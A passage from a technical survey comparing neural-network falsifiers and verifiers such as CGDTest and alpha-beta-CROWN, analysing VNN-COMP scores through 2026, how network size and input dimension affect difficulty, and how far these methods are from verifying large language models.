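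The claim of "over 1500%" for the flow constraint is arithmetically correct, since the genetic algorithm's score gives 1,585%. But the percentage mostly reflects the penalty for unsolved problems, because the genetic algorithm solved only 16 to 31 of the 650 problems, and a tool that solved none would have given 1,627%. The comparison included only two competing tools, the genetic algorithm and random fuzzing, and neither uses gradients.

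The dashes are evidence about expressiveness, but they don't show how fast AutoAttack would be on a disguised constraint if it could be given one. DNNF's conversion offers a way to do that. For a classifier with ten classes, DNNF could build nine two-class networks, one for each linear case of the constraint, and run standard attacks on them. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes would need 999 networks. The conversion doesn't work for the flow constraint, which isn't linear, so CGDTest's advantage on that constraint is harder to dismiss.

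On the ℓ∞ ball, which all the tools could handle, AutoAttack beat CGDTest by 1,017 seconds over 650 instances. The two are about equal, since that gap is smaller than the time penalty for a single failure. A user apparently loses little on the standard test by choosing CGDTest, the more expressive tool. The verifiers were also more expressive than the standard attacks in this experiment, since all five could express the disguised constraint.

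### How PAR2 decided the text experiment

CGDTest changed a classifier's label for 73 of 100 tweets, while pso, the most successful of five attacks designed for language, changed it for 74. But CGDTest had the better (lower) PAR2 score, 32,604 against 33,344.

If the time limit was again 600 seconds, the scores can be taken apart as follows:

| Tool | Failures | Charge for failures | Time on successes | Average success |
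|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGDTest | 27 | 32,400 s | 204 s | 2.8 s |
| pso | 26 | 31,200 s | 2,144 s | 29 s |

CGDTest ranked higher because it was about ten times faster when it succeeded, which outweighed its one extra failure. But if the time limit were raised above about 970 seconds and neither tool solved any more tweets, pso would rank higher. A tester who wants as many violations as possible would reasonably prefer pso, and one with little time would prefer CGDTest.

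The experiment is evidence that users can specify constraints on text with CGDTest, but the tested classifier had only about 100,000 parameters, so it doesn't show that CGDTest works on large language models.

### CGDTest among the verifiers

After the 2021 competition, Nagisetty and colleagues ran CGDTest on the benchmarks it supported. They ranked it fifth of 13 tools by PAR2 score, with 11,009 against 7,373 for α,β-CROWN. DNNF came last with 22,849.

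In that comparison, Nagisetty and colleagues report that CGDTest came second on ACAS Xu, which is puzzling because CGDTest can only find violations and three-quarters of the properties in that benchmark hold. In the 2026 version, 139 of the 186 properties hold and 47 are false, and the best tools in 2021 also found 47 violations. CGDTest should therefore have failed on about 139 properties and ranked far below the verifiers that proved most of them. Nagisetty and colleagues don't explain the ranking. Perhaps the score covered only the false properties, or the program counted a failed search as an answer.

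CGDTest entered the 2022 competition and came fifth of 11 with 408.4 points, against 1,274.9 for α,β-CROWN. Nagisetty and colleagues describe it as the only incomplete tool in the competition. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, and a falsifier can earn points only where violations exist.

The 2026 results give a rough idea of how high a falsifier can score. A falsifier that found every violation α,β-CROWN found that year but proved nothing would have scored about 730 of the 2,400 possible points and come ninth of 13. That is 31% of the winning score, while CGDTest's score in 2022 was 32% of that year's winning score. The share of false properties changes from year to year, so the match may be a coincidence, but 32% is a respectable result for a tool that can't prove anything.

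### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when the organisers ranked seven tools on 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in the second. It scored 1,566.9 of 1,600 points in the main track and solved 2,575 problems.

Nearly all the points α,β-CROWN missed come from one doubtful result. On 200 problems with CIFAR-100 classifiers, the verifier NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 violations. Those add up to 219, so the two tools got credit for contradictory answers on at least 19 problems. Kaulen and colleagues published a second ranking that allows for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples. In that ranking, NNV had 19 incorrect results and α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600.

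In July 2026 there were 13 tools, with 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks in the main track and 245 problems from six benchmarks in the second. These are the top five in the main track:

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Problems solved | Proofs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
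| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main track and got credit for all 245 problems in the second. Vibecheck was new. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it in the main track.

α,β-CROWN's 94% depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the main track comes from safeNLP, a benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of it. Without safeNLP, its share falls to 91%. Some benchmarks deliberately leave out easy problems. One has 60 problems for image classifiers trained to be robust, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 with an average time limit of six minutes.

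The scores don't show an unfair advantage for α,β-CROWN, even though its developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. Vibecheck scored slightly higher on those seven (646 points against 644), while α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on all 17 others.

Comparing results on the same benchmark across years shows progress better. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems in 2025 and 160 of 200 in 2026, though the organisers draw new pictures each year, so some of the gain may be due to chance. Results on ACAS Xu have improved more. The first attempts to verify its properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

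SuperSimple, the baseline that runs a gradient attack and then two rounds of bounds, found 1,007 violations in the competition, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. A simple attack is therefore enough to find most of the violations in these benchmarks, and the more complex methods matter mainly for proofs.

### When a tool gives wrong answers

PAR2, as Nagisetty and colleagues define it, does not penalize wrong answers. In VNN-COMP, each wrong answer cancels 15 correct results, which can change the ranking. On the safeNLP benchmark in 2026, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems but scored zero because another 86 of its results were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Without those penalties, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

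The competition penalizes a wrong answer only if somebody finds the error. ACT, a verifier that came tenth, got credit for proving all 200 rules for vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's perfect score is surprising because transformers are the harder architecture and it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed every picture that a strong attack could make the network misclassify, so probably nobody would find a counterexample to a false proof. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or it may have a bug, and the competition results don't show which.

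Rounding produces a milder version of the problem. On a 2026 benchmark for adaptive cruise control with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, opposite answers to at least one problem both earned points. The likely cause is the competition's small tolerance on outputs, which lets a tool score with a counterexample that narrowly fails to violate the property, without invalidating another tool's proof.

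### Verifiers on the 138-million-parameter network

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 rules for this network, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per rule. These results are evidence against the claim by Nagisetty and colleagues that verifiers don't scale to networks of this size.

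However, each rule concerns only one picture. Some rules let a single pixel change, and others let all 150,528 input numbers change. Stanley Bak proposed the benchmark, but his description doesn't give the size of the permitted change. It is probably very small, because ImageNet classifiers without special training usually have adversarial examples within one or two of the 255 steps of brightness, yet no tool found a violation of any of the 18 rules.

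The two results are compatible because CGDTest found adversarial examples for a network of this size in a fairly wide ball, while the verifiers proved that none exist in much smaller regions. For radii in between, an attack may fail and a proof may take too long, in which case the user still doesn't know whether an adversarial example exists.

### Parameters, neurons, inputs, regions and formulas

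When researchers write that a tool "scales", they usually mean the number of parameters. The 2026 results show how badly that number predicts difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Numbers per input | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200, all proofs |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45, all violations |
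| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 of 6, all violations |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18, all proofs |

The vision transformers are among the smallest networks in the table, but they account for 77 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zeros that the designer added to make the networks fit a standard layout. Because these networks have only two inputs, even SobolBox, which samples outputs and can't really prove anything, gave the right answer on all 32.

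For verifiers, the number of undecided neurons is a better guide. The benchmark ReluSplitter isolates its effect by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function but have more undecided neurons. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, PyRAT solved 94 and NNV solved 57. A gradient attack should be much less sensitive to this rewriting, because the outputs and their slopes stay the same almost everywhere.

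The input dimension matters most to tools that sample. SobolBox returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 inputs, because its sequence of sample points isn't defined beyond that. A large input can help an attack that follows gradients, since there are more numbers to change. The Collins Aerospace network has by far the largest input in the competition, at 1.2 million numbers. α,β-CROWN and four other tools found violations on it, and three of those four found all six. No tool proved any of the six rules there, because all six were false.

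A larger input region makes a proof harder on a given network, but a network trained differently can be easier to verify even on a larger region. Konstantin Kaulen, who designed the benchmark of robust classifiers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. For the wider of two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist changes of 2/255, 14.3% of the problems timed out. For a network of the same design trained to resist changes of 8/255, 1.3% timed out, although the region was four times as wide in every direction. The second network was less accurate, at 58% compared with 85%. Training for the larger radius probably made its neurons easier to bound but lowered its accuracy.

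Researchers have studied the effect of formula size least. One of the few direct tests is DL2's experiment, in which doubling the number of comparisons made most searches fail. In VNN-COMP, most rules still require only robustness. The new format allows richer rules, such as a comparison of two versions of a network, but the competition tested this on ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of those problems, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

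Verifiers have therefore mostly handled either complex rules on small networks or simple rules on large ones. An exception is a benchmark whose networks have up to 68 million parameters. Each joins an image generator to a second network that estimates how far away the car in the picture is. The estimate must match the distance given to the generator as input. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, eight of them with proofs. But the combined network has only five inputs, each confined to a small range, and the rule uses the second network's estimate in place of the real distance.

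### The main tools side by side

The largest networks in this table come from each tool's own experiments or from the competition. Developers report size in different units, so the entries show roughly what people have tried but do not rank the tools.

| Tool | Constraints accepted | Access needed | Largest network reported | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | Any terms with gradients; several networks | Weights | ImageNet classifiers, 150,528 inputs | None |
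| CGDTest | Any terms with gradients | Weights | 138 million parameters | None |
| DNNF | Linear inequalities over a box | Weights, for most attacks | Two classifiers, about 650,000 neurons together | None |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear and some nonlinear rules; several networks | Weights | 138 million parameters | Proof or counterexample, if it finishes |
| NESAL's verifier | Linear rules over several networks, including detectors | Weights | Three hidden layers of 35 neurons | Proof or counterexample, relative to the detector |
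| MLCheck | Assumptions and assertions in Python | Outputs | Two hidden layers, 100 inputs | None |
| NOMOS | Python code that compares several runs | Outputs | 1.6 million parameters | None |
| RBT4DNN | If-then rules over named features | Outputs | ImageNet classifiers | None |
| LLMorph | Relations between texts | Outputs | GPT-4, size unpublished | None |
| BEAVER | Any program that accepts or rejects a response | Token probabilities | 70 billion parameters | Bounds on a probability, for one prompt |

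Where the guarantee is "None", a tester who draws inputs independently, as NOMOS and RBT4DNN allow, still gets the statistical bound of about 3/n on the violation rate.

Among the tools that need access to a network's weights, CGDTest and α,β-CROWN now scale to the same network size. They differ in the kinds of rules they accept and the kinds of results they give. CGDTest can search for examples that meet a flow-based constraint, on which Nagisetty and colleagues could not run any of the verifiers they tried. α,β-CROWN can show that no violation exists, which CGDTest can't do even for the smallest network. The tools that need only a network's outputs accept the least restricted rules.

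### How far this is from today's language models

Language models with openly released weights now reach about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. This gap in size is wider for proofs about attention. Even on the competition's tiny vision transformers, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems unsolved.

In safeNLP, the competition's text benchmark, tools check a small network that classifies a language model's output. To build the benchmark, researchers took sentences such as users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot, and wrote variants of each with the same meaning. A language model then converted every variant into 30 numbers. Each rule requires the small network, which has 128 hidden neurons, to give the same class to every point in the smallest box around one sentence's variants. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these rules and found violations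 of the other 662. The proofs cover only the small network, just as CGDTest's text experiment covered only the last layers of a larger model. A violation is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that the language model would convert into it.

Language models are also larger by the other measures of scale. They apply the same weights to every token, so the number of neuron values grows with the length of the text while the number of parameters stays fixed. The input region can also be far larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a rule about every possible 100-token prompt covers 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, whereas each of BEAVER's proofs for models with 70 billion parameters covers a single prompt.
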